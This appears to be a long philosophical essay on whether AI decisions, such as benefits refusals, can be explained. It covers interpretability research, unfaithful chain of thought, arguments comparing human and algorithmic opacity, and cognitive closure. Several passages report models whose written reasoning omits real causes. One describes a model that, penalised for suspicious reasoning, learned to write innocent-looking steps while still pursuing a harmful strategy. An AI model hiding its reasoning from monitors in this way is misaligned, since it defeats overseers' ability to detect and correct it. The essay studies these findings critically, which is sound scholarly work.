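| What to read to follow one refusal | Ten lines | 20 questions | Up to 100 billion multiplications for each word |
| What to read to know the whole rule | Ten lines | Up to 1,048,576 endings | 100 billion numbers that mean little one by one |

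### Whether anyone could know the steps

Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, ties epistemic opacity to a particular time, since a person may later learn what she does not know now. He uses a stronger term, *essential* epistemic opacity, for cases where her nature makes it impossible for her ever to know all the relevant steps.

Neural networks plainly meet Humphreys's weaker definition of opacity. Whether they meet his stronger one, essential opacity, depends on which elements of the calculation are relevant. If every multiplication is relevant, they do, since a person checking one a second would need more than 3,000 years to check 100 billion. But by that standard a weather simulation is essentially opaque as well, although meteorologists can often explain why it predicts rain. Humphreys also observes that relevance can depend on the person, since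 one reader may need a step in a proof that another finds trivial. If researchers can find a short description of a network's calculation that covers everything that matters to the result, the network was opaque only in the weaker sense. San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity comes in degrees, which suits networks better than a choice between two categories.

*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* gives separate reasons for calling large trained systems opaque in practice and in principle. The practical argument is strong because developers may retrain a model within weeks or months, so a full review could be out of date before reviewers finish it. The argument from principle is that training sets part of the program without a person necessarily overseeing it. That explains why nobody knows the rule at the start, but it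 does not show that nobody could find it out.

*Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) classes the opacity of machine learning as "standard", although a neural network might seem to belong under its "deep" kind. Deep opacity concerns what a set of data might reveal. If the disability agency publishes its claim files without names, no expert can promise that a future method, or a comparison with other records, will not identify the woman with the spinal injury. Better tools cannot remove this kind of opacity, because they could make her easier to identify.

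Selbst and Barocas make a different distinction, between models that people cannot follow and models that people can follow but that make no intuitive sense. Felten's credit model, which uses sock color, is the second kind. A research tool that turned an inscrutable network into a readable list of rules might therefore give its users rules that still make no intuitive sense.

### What researchers can now see inside a network

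One obstacle is that a single neuron often seems to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) worked around this by training a more readable model to imitate parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The more readable model used 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognizable concept. For each input, they then drew a graph of which features drove which others, and checked the graph by altering the original model.

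When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers Austin. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which helped produce Austin. The researchers suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones, and the answer changed to Sacramento. This is good evidence that the Texas step was part of the cause, although the graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

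Another of their cases is closer to an official decision. The researchers described to the model a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and abdominal pain, and it suggested asking her about visual disturbances. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active even though the description never used the word. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model suggested asking about her appetite instead, which fits a gallbladder problem. But when it suggested asking a tired, breathless man about chest pain, they could not tell from the graph whether it was comparing possible diagnoses.

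Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the inputs they tried, and the cases they published are successes. Even in those cases, they found only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Anthropic estimated that the analysis takes a few hours for an input of tens of words, and a disability file can contain thousands.

Newer tools need less expert interpretation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an autoencoder, a system that learns to compress something and rebuild it, that puts a model's internal numbers into ordinary sentences. In the paper's test, which required investigating a deliberately misbehaving model, AI agents equipped with this tool beat the alternatives and could succeed without seeing the model's training data. However, the sentences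 can be false, and they vary with the layer the researcher examines, as the blog post *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* points out. An auditor can use them as leads but would have to confirm them some other way before putting one in a refusal letter.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, argued that his field had misread its main evidence for superposition. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he estimates that about 90 percent of the neurons in Qwen3-32B, a Chinese language model, have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative sides separately. Another 7 percent or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 percent. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI counted only about 1.7 percent of a model's neurons as interpretable, though with a different model and weaker tools. He also revisited a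 famous neuron in an image-recognition network that responded to both cats and cars. He explains that it was detecting a V shape that both have, according to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026) of an MIT Technology Review article.

Critics quoted in the same article were unconvinced. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models. Cammarata and Hilton may be counting different things, since a researcher could know what nearly every neuron responds to and still not know how billions of connections combine them. Cammarata's figures are also preliminary estimates that depend on how strictly he defines one job.

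Two of the largest laboratories have meanwhile lowered their aims. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that their team at Google DeepMind had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to narrower safety problems. Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, partly because models had attacked real computer systems and his team urgently had to help find out why. These changes make a full explanation less likely soon, but they do not show that one is impossible.

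### Written reasoning that leaves out the cause

An agency that asks a model for its reasons may get an explanation that doesn't match how the model reached its answer. Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates that the total is near 92, while a parallel path uses a stored table to work out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. Together the paths give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method taught in school. They traced this longer exchange too and found the same parallel paths. Their explanation is that the model learned to describe arithmetic by imitating human explanations and learned to do arithmetic separately.

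The model wrote that account after it had answered, but many models now write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and these steps could be part of what produces the answer. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it includes the factors that led to the answer. They can test this by adding a suggested answer to a question and checking whether the steps mention the suggestion when the model adopts it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews such experiments. In one, the steps mentioned the suggestion about 25 percent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained to reason at length. A different study found 59 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and 7 percent for DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model.

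The two figures for DeepSeek-R1 show how much the result depends on the test. Barez and colleagues also cite a warning that hint tests can overstate the problem. Written steps that omit the hint might still report other things that mattered. The tests can also understate the problem, since a model that mentions the hint may leave out other influences that the testers didn't plant.

Researchers can also delete a step from a model's written reasoning and see whether the answer changes. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) did this with 16 leading models. In general-purpose models, fewer than 18 percent of the steps were necessary for the answer. In OpenAI's o4-mini, which learned to reason through trial and error, 74 to 88 percent were necessary on five of six tasks, but only 24 percent were on the sixth, which consisted of medical questions. A model that relies on its written steps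 in arithmetic may therefore not rely on them in medicine.

A written reasoning step may have contributed to a model's answer even if the model gives the same answer without it. Barez and colleagues describe a model that explains why the square root of 144 is 12 by writing that 12 times 12 is 144. With that line deleted, it still answers 12, perhaps because it has also memorized the fact. If either route is enough to produce the answer, removing one doesn't show that the model wasn't using it. The title of *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) suggests that difficulty matters too, since a model that can answer an easy question at once has less need of the steps it writes down.

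A language model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, is too unreliable to serve as the official reason for a decision. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, and about 22 percent relied on it as an account of what a model was really doing, including 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI. The review also describes an experiment in which developers penalized a model for suspicious-looking reasoning, and the model learned to write innocent-looking steps while still carrying out the harmful strategy. An agency that rewarded its model for reasons that survive appeals might similarly get more persuasive reasons that don't reflect how the model reached its decisions.

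The newest models may be harder to check in this way. Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) describes reasoning steps inside Claude, such as spotting a bug in code, that never appear in the text users see. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The tools for detecting unwritten steps are also improving. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) presented in *Circuits Updates* a revised version of the technique behind the Axios story, then three months old. The revised version picked out intermediate steps more reliably, though they asked readers to treat the result as preliminary.

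### Explaining a part, a decision and a policy

A researcher who says she can explain a model may mean only that she can explain part of it. Lindsey and colleagues, for example, know what the "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" feature does. They also found it active when the model was completing a citation of volume 36 of a journal, where adding 36 to 1959 gives the year of publication, 1995. When they replaced it with a feature for two numbers ending in 9, the model wrote 1998. But they could not say in general how the model recognizes that a text calls for addition. Similarly, if engineers found a neuron that responds to wheelchairs, they would not yet know whether it had raised or lowered a claimant's score.

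The graphs explain more than this, because each one traces a single answer from input to output. A graph of the refusal might show that an old medical report lowered the score, so the applicant would know what to replace. But each graph holds only for the input that produced it, and the model may treat old reports differently when an applicant is younger or has a different injury.

A court or legislature usually wants to know how a model would treat everyone who might apply. People can learn a lot about this without examining the model's internals, as ProPublica did when it compared COMPAS's error rates for black and white defendants. But testing covers only the cases that somebody tries. A form with 30 yes-or-no questions has more than a billion possible sets of answers, so even a million test runs would cover less than a tenth of a percent of them. Anyone who reads a ten-line formula, by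 contrast, can work out how it would treat any applicant, including those nobody thought to test.

### Models that people can read from the start

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin concludes that for high-stakes decisions people should use models they can understand from the start, rather than try to explain a black box afterward. She argues that a simple explanation of a complicated model must be wrong in some cases, because if it matched the model in every case, it could replace the model. An applicant judged by such a model cannot know whether the explanation is wrong in her case.

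Rudin and her colleagues also showed that readable models can be accurate. One of their programs learned a short list of rules from the Broward County records that ProPublica had used. The list predicts a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offenses, and for anyone with more than three. It was about as accurate as COMPAS. Readable models can also reveal mistakes. Researchers spotted the misleading asthma pattern in the pneumonia data because one of the models they had trained on it was a list of rules that included the pattern. A neural network trained on the same data had probably learned it too, but nobody would have seen it there.

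The usual objection to readable models is that they are less accurate. The gap is much larger for photographs, speech and free text, where a network has to learn which combinations of pixels or words matter, than for data that fit in a table, such as ages and past offenses, where it is often small or absent. Barez and colleagues discuss attempts to build language models with far fewer active connections, which researchers can trace more easily. These models perform worse, and matching an ordinary model would currently take an impractically large network.

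Accuracy matters to applicants as well. If a network wrongly refused five applicants in a hundred and a formula wrongly refused eight, choosing the formula would deny three more people their allowance so that the agency could explain its decisions to everyone else. That may be too many, but an agency can find out how much the error rates differ only by building both systems and comparing them.

An agency may be able to combine a language model with a published formula. In a disability claim, the answers on the form fit in a table, but the doctors' letters do not. A language model could extract facts from the letters, such as how far the applicant can walk, and the formula could turn those facts into points. Nobody could fully explain how the model read the letters, but if it recorded 200 meters where her doctor wrote 20, the applicant could see the error and correct it.

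### What better tools may not remove

Some of today's opacity comes from poor tools and careless design. When researchers first studied the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, they could interpret almost none of the neurons there. Cammarata reports that after ordinary improvements to the network's structure, with no change in its size or training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. Nobody made those improvements to make the network easier to interpret, so developers who aimed for that might do better, provided they do not also train models to look harmless to the tools that inspect them.

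Other cases may be hard to explain with any tool because the true reason is long. Lindsey and colleagues noticed that in harder medical cases the model seems to apply many rules of thumb at once. Suppose engineers could trace the disability score completely and found that it fell two points short because of 5,000 small influences. The ten largest together account for a tenth of a point. A letter listing those ten would be accurate but would leave out 95 percent of the reason. Nobody could shorten the full account without making it less true, although a team with enough time could check every item in it.

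Researchers do not yet know how often models decide this way, because they have mostly traced short inputs and mostly published the cases that worked. If this is common, interpretability research will help auditors much more than applicants. Auditors could confirm, for instance, that none of the 5,000 influences was the applicant's place of birth.

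## Are algorithms held to a stricter standard than people?

An auditor who traced a disability score to 5,000 small influences would know more about the model than anybody knows about the nurse who ticked "some help". Her judgment presumably had many small causes too, such as her tiredness and her impression of the previous applicant, but nobody asks her to list them. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that this is a double standard, because people demand explanations from algorithms that no human official could give.

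### The argument

One of their examples is a 2018 report by a committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the UK parliament. The committee thought it unacceptable to use an AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system could give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. It accepted that this might delay the use of neural networks. The philosopher Scott Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces the case against such demands to three lines:

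1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If they are, it is a mistake to demand that they be more transparent.
3. The demand is therefore a mistake.

Hill disagrees with the argument and states it a little more bluntly than Zerilli and colleagues do. They support a right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions, but they object to explanations that aim at a model's internal workings. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they distinguish between explaining behavior by physical make-up, by design, and by beliefs and desires, which Dennett calls the intentional stance. If Mary stays home on Saturday night, her friends want to hear that she overspent last week and is saving for a house, not what her neurons were doing. Judges explain their rulings in the same way, and Zerilli and colleagues think algorithmic decisions should be explained this way too.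 They give the example of an insurer that tells a driver she would have qualified for the cheapest rate if no more than 10 percent of her driving had been at night.

They also think people overestimate how much judges reveal. Appeal courts rarely overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was telling the truth, because only the trial judge saw the witness. A judge who has already settled on a fair outcome may search the precedents until one seems to support it.

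### How well people explain their own choices

The first premise depends on psychology. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published experiments in which people misreported why they had done things. In the best known, 52 passersby examined four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

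Another of these experiments is closer to the nurse's situation. Students watched an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. He was warm in one version and cold in the other. Most students who saw the warm version liked his looks, mannerisms and accent, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The second group said these traits had made them dislike him, but their dislike of him had made the traits seem irritating. Similarly, a nurse who dislikes an applicant might sincerely write that the applicant's answers seemed exaggerated.

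Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that some participants may have denied an influence to avoid looking silly. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) also objects that skeptics of introspection confuse the process of deciding with its psychological causes. A shopper may know that she compared the stockings and settled on one pair without knowing what made that pair look better. This is a fair defense of introspection, but it doesn't much help the refused applicant, who wants to know the cause of the refusal.

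In *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) observed that Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness studies, yet no research program was continuing its work. They proposed a new method, which they called choice blindness. In their first experiment, published in 2005, participants looked at photographs of two faces and chose the more attractive one. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it, but sometimes used sleight of hand to substitute the other face. Participants objected to only 13 percent of the swaps. Otherwise they mostly accepted the face they had rejected and explained why they liked it.

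Other researchers have repeated the finding, but the size of the effect depends on the materials and on when researchers ask. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, 32 people in Singapore objected at once to 17 percent of the swaps, but by the end of the session 24 of them had reported at least one. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* found that about 10 percent of adolescents spoke up at the time and more than half did afterward. According to *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, people noticed 34 percent of swaps between neutral faces but only 18 percent between sad ones.

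Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, suspected that many participants notice the swap and keep quiet. They measured the pupils of people looking at the swapped pictures, because pupils widen with surprise. In two experiments with 64 people in all, pupils widened on swapped trials whether or not the person said anything. A wider pupil doesn't prove that someone was consciously aware of the swap, and some comparisons included as few as 11 people. Still, the result makes it doubtful that most participants were blind to their own choices.

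It is less reassuring about official reasons. If participants knew that they had not chosen the picture, they were politely inventing reasons for a choice they had never made. An official who does this and a nurse who really doesn't know why she disliked an applicant both give the applicant a false reason, but by the remedy test only the official is keeping a secret, which she could disclose if pressed.

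The best evidence against the first premise comes from Adam Morris and three colleagues, in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025). They asked people to choose repeatedly between rental homes that differed on nine attributes, such as size and kitchen quality. They used a statistical model to estimate from these choices how much weight each person had put on each attribute, then compared the estimates with the weights people reported. The average correlation was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for the homes. For choices between films, the correlation was 0.57.

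Participants identified the weights behind their choices more accurately than other people who saw the same choices and were paid for working them out, so they were not just guessing from their own behavior. They were less accurate in describing their method, such as whether they had relied on a single attribute. Between 35 and 47 percent got it fully right, compared with about 17 percent by guessing.

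A nurse who scores applicants on a list of factors is in a similar position to these participants, so she can probably say fairly accurately that walking distance counted for more than living alone. But the choices in the experiments were artificial, with the attributes set out in a table, and Morris and colleagues warn that people may be motivated to remain ignorant of their social biases. In the stockings experiment, position was not among the factors people considered. The experiments suggest that people know fairly well how they weighed the factors they considered, but much less about other influences on their choices.

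The first premise is therefore too strong. It may hold for hunches and prejudices, but the nurse's account of a structured assessment could well be more accurate than a language model's written reasoning, which often omits what drove the answer.

Giving a reason can also change what a person does next. Some philosophers call this "mindshaping". Someone who gives a reason commits herself to acting on it, and other people will criticize her if she doesn't. There is some evidence for this in the choice-blindness experiments, where participants who had explained why they liked a swapped face tended to choose that face when they saw the pair again. In a study where researchers altered people's answers about politics, the resulting change in opinion could last a week, especially among those who had given reasons. So a nurse's inaccurate reason may become a true description of how she treats later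 applicants. A program that produces explanations for a separate model usually has no such effect on the model. But mindshaping comes too late for the applicant whose claim the nurse has already decided, and it would do harm if the reason was bad.

### Why officials seem easier to understand

People may also demand less of officials because they think they understand them. *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable* (Young 2022) describes experiments in which Andrea Bonezzi, Massimiliano Ostinelli and Johann Melzner tested this. Online participants read about an expert or an algorithm deciding whether a defendant would reoffend, whether an MRI scan showed a disease, or whom to hire after a video interview, and then rated how well they understood the process. In all three cases, they reported understanding it better when an expert was deciding.

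Another group first had to explain how the expert or the algorithm would reach the decision, which usually makes people realize how little they know. Their ratings fell for both, but more for the expert, and in some cases the gap disappeared. Bonezzi and colleagues concluded that people have a stronger illusion of understanding human decisions than algorithmic ones. Two further experiments suggest that this is because people imagine an expert thinks as they would. When participants read that predicting reoffending was easy for non-experts, they felt they understood the human expert better, but their ratings for the algorithm did not change. When they thought about how they differed from a radiologist, they felt they understood the radiologist less, but the same exercise did not change their ratings for the algorithm.

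These ratings measure only how well people feel they understand. Projection may also be partly justified. A patient cannot read a scan, but she knows from experience what it is like to be tired, rushed or afraid of missing something, as a radiologist can be. She has no comparable way to guess what would mislead a neural network.

Research on attitudes to algorithms fits this picture only loosely. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025) cites studies in which people tended to prefer human decisions to algorithmic ones. But the laypeople in Schneiders and colleagues' experiments were more willing to act on a language model's legal advice than on a lawyer's when they did not know which was which. People may therefore care more about whether advice is labelled as algorithmic than about its content. A 2024 study by Senoner and colleagues, cited in the same paper, found that experts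 using a transparent algorithm were better at following its correct recommendations and rejecting its wrong ones. This is a reason to want transparency from algorithms, whatever people think of the label, even if a radiologist could not offer the same.

### A crash and a picture of a dog

Even if humans and algorithms were equally opaque, there could be reasons to hold algorithms to a higher standard. Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, describe two kinds of situation in which they think this is justified.

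In the first case, a system's design may be faulty. Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, crashed in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Software that adjusted the plane's angle relied on a single sensor, and when the sensor failed, the software pushed the nose down. In the language of beliefs and desires, the software "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to lower it. That description is accurate but doesn't help anyone prevent another crash, because the fault was a design that relied on one sensor.

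Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that human behavior sometimes needs this kind of explanation too. If a neurological disorder makes someone swear involuntarily, it would be misleading to say that she wanted to insult anybody. But scientists often cannot explain behavior from the structure of the brain, whereas engineers can usually at least inspect a program's design. Engineers can also change the design, and Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that this makes people more responsible for what algorithms do than for what other people do. Another possible reason, which they mention but do not develop, is that humans have a right to privacy. An agency should not scan its nurse's brain, even if the scan would explain her decision, but it can inspect its model without violating any such right of the model's.

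This is a good argument for letting experts inspect a system's design, but it gives less guidance on what to tell an applicant. The aircraft software was an ordinary program that engineers could open and understand, unlike a large neural network.

The second situation involves what Günther and Kasirzadeh call "proper" black boxes, systems whose reasons people cannot know. They imagine a network that looks for dogs in pictures made up of 1,200 color values. Its deciding feature might be one value raised to the seventh power, divided by the cube of another and multiplied by two more terms. The network may be very accurate, but nobody can translate that feature into a belief such as "dogs have four legs". A what-if explanation, such as that the network would have found a dog if the second pixel had been blue, may be true but doesn't let anyone predict its verdict on the next picture. By Dennett's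 own standard, an explanation in terms of beliefs has to make behavior predictable, so no such explanation is available here.

Zerilli and colleagues' insurance example works because the driver already knows what "driving at night" means. A what-if explanation also makes sense for a disability form, since its questions are in words. A photograph of the applicant's home or a recording of her voice is more like the dog picture. An agency that wants to explain its model the way a judge explains a ruling should keep such data out of the model.

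### Hill's new kind of human

Hill grants the first premise but rejects the second, because two decision-makers can be equally transparent while the hidden part of one is more dangerous. Human brains evolved slowly in similar environments, so their hidden processes are fairly stable and much the same from person to person. AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and pursue different goals. Some theorists fear that a powerful AI could find a catastrophic way to carry out harmless instructions, such as turning the universe into paper clips, which no human official would do however obscure her motives. Hill's more everyday worry is discrimination, because a model may develop new prejudices and new ways to hide them, whereas people's prejudices are at least predictable.

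Hill anticipates the charge that he is prejudiced in favor of humans. He imagines new kinds of people who change as fast as AI does, in as many different environments, and whose hidden processes might be as indifferent to human concerns. He thinks nobody should entrust decisions to them either.

Suppose one of these people applies for the nurse's job. She is articulate, and the reasons she gives for her assessments sound just like her colleagues'. Last year's version of her was excellent, but she has changed twice since, and no one has known anyone like her for long. A sensible agency would not let her decide claims alone just because her reasons sound good. It would probably have her assess old cases with known outcomes, compare her with experienced nurses and repeat the tests each time she changed.

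So Hill seems right that what matters is how well people know a decision-maker's hidden tendencies, not whether it is human. But the agency responded to the new nurse by testing her more, not by asking her for longer explanations. Hill concludes that AI needs a higher standard of transparency, whereas his thought experiment supports a higher standard of *proof*. Inspecting the model's insides could help to meet that standard, though good tests might be enough.

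His claim that human opacity is uniform also needs a qualification. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) points out that two identical cases may get different results from different judges, or even from the same judge, and that judges remain biased in some respects even when they have to give reasons. A model that the agency has frozen will normally treat identical files identically if the agency sets it up to do so, which makes it more stable than a judge in that sense.

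People tend to make similar kinds of mistakes. An overworked nurse may be harsh on Friday afternoons, and a tribunal knows to ask about that. But an experienced doctor would be unlikely to make the pneumonia model's mistake about patients with asthma. A frozen model can be perfectly consistent and still make a mistake of this kind in an unusual case.

### One model and a million claims

Another reason for treating algorithms more strictly is that one model can decide millions of cases. Zerilli and colleagues reply that some people have just as much influence, such as a leader who can send an army to war or the judges of a supreme court, whose rulings bind a whole country. They think the standard should depend on what is at stake. For web search, it may be enough to certify a system before use, much as a qualification certifies a professional. Parole decisions and medical screening also need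 regular independent checks on performance, whether a person or an algorithm is deciding. On this view, a nationwide benefits model faces a stricter standard than one nurse only because its decisions, like a minister's, affect many more people.

This reply is correct but incomplete, because scale also affects how many errors appeals can correct. Suppose a million people qualify for the allowance, and 2,000 nurses assess 500 of them each. If every nurse wrongly refuses 5 percent, 50,000 people are refused, the same number as with a single model that has the same error rate. If they all appeal and a second nurse judges each case independently and is wrong equally often, 2,500 people remain without the allowance. If the agency instead runs the same files through the same model again, all 50,000 do.

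Real nurses are no more independent than surgeons who learned from the same textbooks, so the second look would correct fewer mistakes than this. It would still correct some, whereas rerunning the model would correct none. The standard of transparency can stay the same, as Zerilli and colleagues want, only if the agency provides a second assessor that doesn't share the first one's faults.

*Beyond Explanation* (2026) also observes that algorithms make identical decisions across thousands of cases, which creates patterns that outsiders can verify. A tester can ask Felten's what-if questions and see how the score changes. Nobody can test a nurse this way, because the nurse would remember the applicant. *Beyond Explanation* concludes that affected people should have a right to run such tests without seeing the company's code, through licensed representatives in high-risk areas. This would hold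 algorithms to a stricter standard than people, mainly because algorithms can be tested this way.

### Someone to question

An official can also be fired, fined or imprisoned, and an algorithm can't. Zerilli and colleagues think this difference is irrelevant to transparency. They argue that society threatens officials with punishment because officials may be greedy, lazy or spiteful. Machines don't have these faults, so on this view punishment only brings people up to the standard of machines.

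That answers a worry about the model's motives, but the people who buy, sell and run the model have motives too. A vendor wants to keep its contract, and a ministry may want to cut its budget. Robodebt had no motives either, but officials kept it running for years although some had reason to doubt that it was legal. Somebody therefore still has to answer for an automated decision, and an agency that says "the system decided" leaves nobody for the threat of punishment to influence.

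A lawyer can also cross-examine a human decision-maker but not an algorithm, as *Beyond Explanation* notes. Cross-examination can be useful even though the psychology experiments suggest that the nurse may not know why she ticked "some help". A good lawyer would ask mostly about other things, such as how long the visit lasted and whether the nurse saw the applicant climb the stairs. The nurse can answer those questions without insight into her own mind, and her answers may be enough to overturn the refusal.

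Zerilli and colleagues doubt that adding more people makes decisions much clearer. They cite a 1978 experiment in which people waiting to use a photocopier were more willing to let someone go first if she gave a reason, even the empty reason that she had to make copies. They concede that an informal queue is different from a public committee. They also say that if a committee is more transparent than one machine, the comparison is unfair, because a committee is more transparent than one person too. But an applicant never deals with a nurse or a model alone. The nurse has a supervisor, a file and an appeal tribunal around her, and the model has whatever the agency has put around it. The agency has to choose between these whole arrangements.

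### What carries over

The double standard argument succeeds against a demand that a model be transparent simply because it is a machine. It doesn't follow that an agency can replace the nurse with an equally opaque model and leave everything else as it was. People tolerate the nurse's opacity partly because of other safeguards, several of which stop working when a model takes her place:

| Safeguard | How it works with a nurse | What a model would need |
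|---|---|---|
| Familiar mistakes | People have long experience of tired or biased assessors | Tests on past cases, repeated for every new version |
| A second look | Another nurse assesses the claim | A human assessor, or a separate system with different faults |
| Questioning | A tribunal asks her what she saw | A right to change entries and rerun the model |
| Someone to blame | She and her supervisor answer for the decision | A named official who answers for adopting the model |

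An agency that has supplied everything in the last column has a good case for giving applicants the kind of reasons a nurse would give, without explaining the model's weights. It should still let experts inspect the design, since that is possible with a model and may reveal a fault like the one in the aircraft. The Arkansas department could not have made this case, because the officials in charge could not explain the algorithm they had adopted, even though it was far easier to follow than a nurse's mind.

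## Could some reasoning be beyond any human mind?

A tribunal trying to work out what misled a nurse can use concepts its members share with her, such as tiredness, dislike and exaggeration. A machine might reason with concepts that no person has or could acquire. The tribunal would then not know what to ask about, and disclosure, teaching and better tools would all fail.

### McGinn and the monkey

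The usual name for this possibility, cognitive closure, comes from Colin McGinn's *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989). A type of mind is cognitively closed to a property or theory if it cannot form the concepts needed to grasp it. No training could give a monkey the concept of an electron, for example, even though electrons are all around it. Monkeys can grasp some things that rats cannot, and McGinn saw no reason to think that humans are the first species without such limits. No species can perceive every property of things, and he thought that the ability to form concepts is probably limited in the same way.

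McGinn also used Noam Chomsky's distinction between problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, and mysteries, which are beyond them. Chomsky thought these abilities and limits have the same source. Children can learn a language from the scraps they overhear because their minds consider only some of the possible grammars, and a mind built to learn some things so easily will be poorly suited to learning others.

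McGinn thought that how the brain produces consciousness was one such mystery. People can observe their consciousness only by introspection and a brain only by looking at it, and he thought that neither method could lead them to whatever connects the two. In *Too hard for our kind of mind*, a London Review of Books essay, the philosopher Jerry Fodor summed up the idea by saying that people are either not smart enough for the problem or "smart in the wrong way", and added that these may be the same thing. The difference might matter for a machine. If it is only faster than people, they could follow its reasoning given enough time, but if it is smart in a different way, extra time might not help.

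### Four obstacles that look alike

Suppose the disability agency's model refuses the woman with the spinal injury, and engineers with full access to the model cannot understand its reasoning. At least four different obstacles could be stopping them, and only one of them is closure:

| Obstacle | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The reasoning is too long | A proof of 60,000 pages | Time, more readers or a shorter version |
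| It has too many parts to consider at once | An old medical report that counts differently depending on age, injury, income and housing together | Paper, diagrams, working through one case at a time |
| It uses a concept that nobody has learned yet | Negative numbers, before anyone taught them | Teaching |
| It uses a concept that no human could form | Electrons, for a monkey | Nothing |

People can hold only a few interacting factors in mind at once. In 2005 Graeme Halford and three colleagues asked academics and graduate students to interpret graphs in which the effect of one factor depended on several others. They managed three factors, did worse with four, and did no better than guessing with five. Writing the factors down can get around this limit. If each of the five is a yes-or-no matter, anyone can list all 32 combinations in a table and look up the one that applies.

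Until somebody learns a concept, people cannot tell whether it is merely unfamiliar or impossible for humans to grasp. One successful lesson shows that people can learn it, but any number of failures might only mean that the teaching was bad. People can be confident that monkeys cannot grasp the concept of an electron because people have the concept and can see that monkeys lack it. No human can judge human limits in the same way. A smarter machine perhaps could, but people would have to trust its judgment.

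### Whether understanding the question is enough

Daniel Dennett objected in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) that McGinn's animals, unlike people, cannot even ask the questions they are unable to answer. Monkeys cannot ask about electrons and so are not baffled by them, but people can ask how the brain produces consciousness. People also have a language in which they can build an unlimited number of sentences, and if some of those sentences state the answer, people should be able to read it.

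But a question can be much easier to understand than its answer. Pierre de Fermat stated his last theorem in the 1630s using only whole numbers and powers. Andrew Wiles's proof of it in the 1990s relied on mathematics that Fermat could not have followed without years of teaching. Mathematicians did learn those concepts, so the example doesn't show closure, but it does show that people can understand a question without having the concepts in its answer. The applicant understands the question "Why was I refused?", but she can't infer from this whether she could understand the model's reason.

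Dennett's argument also covers only questions that people can ask. If some matters are beyond human understanding, they may include questions that would never occur to anyone. A machine's decision on a claim could depend on the answer to such a question without anyone noticing.

### Thoughts that nobody could translate

Donald Davidson made a more radical objection in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974). He argued that to interpret a stranger's speech, a listener has to assume that the stranger is mostly right about the world and then work out what the words must mean. If this never produces a translation, the listener has no reason to call the noises speech. So nothing could count as evidence that a creature has wholly untranslatable thoughts.

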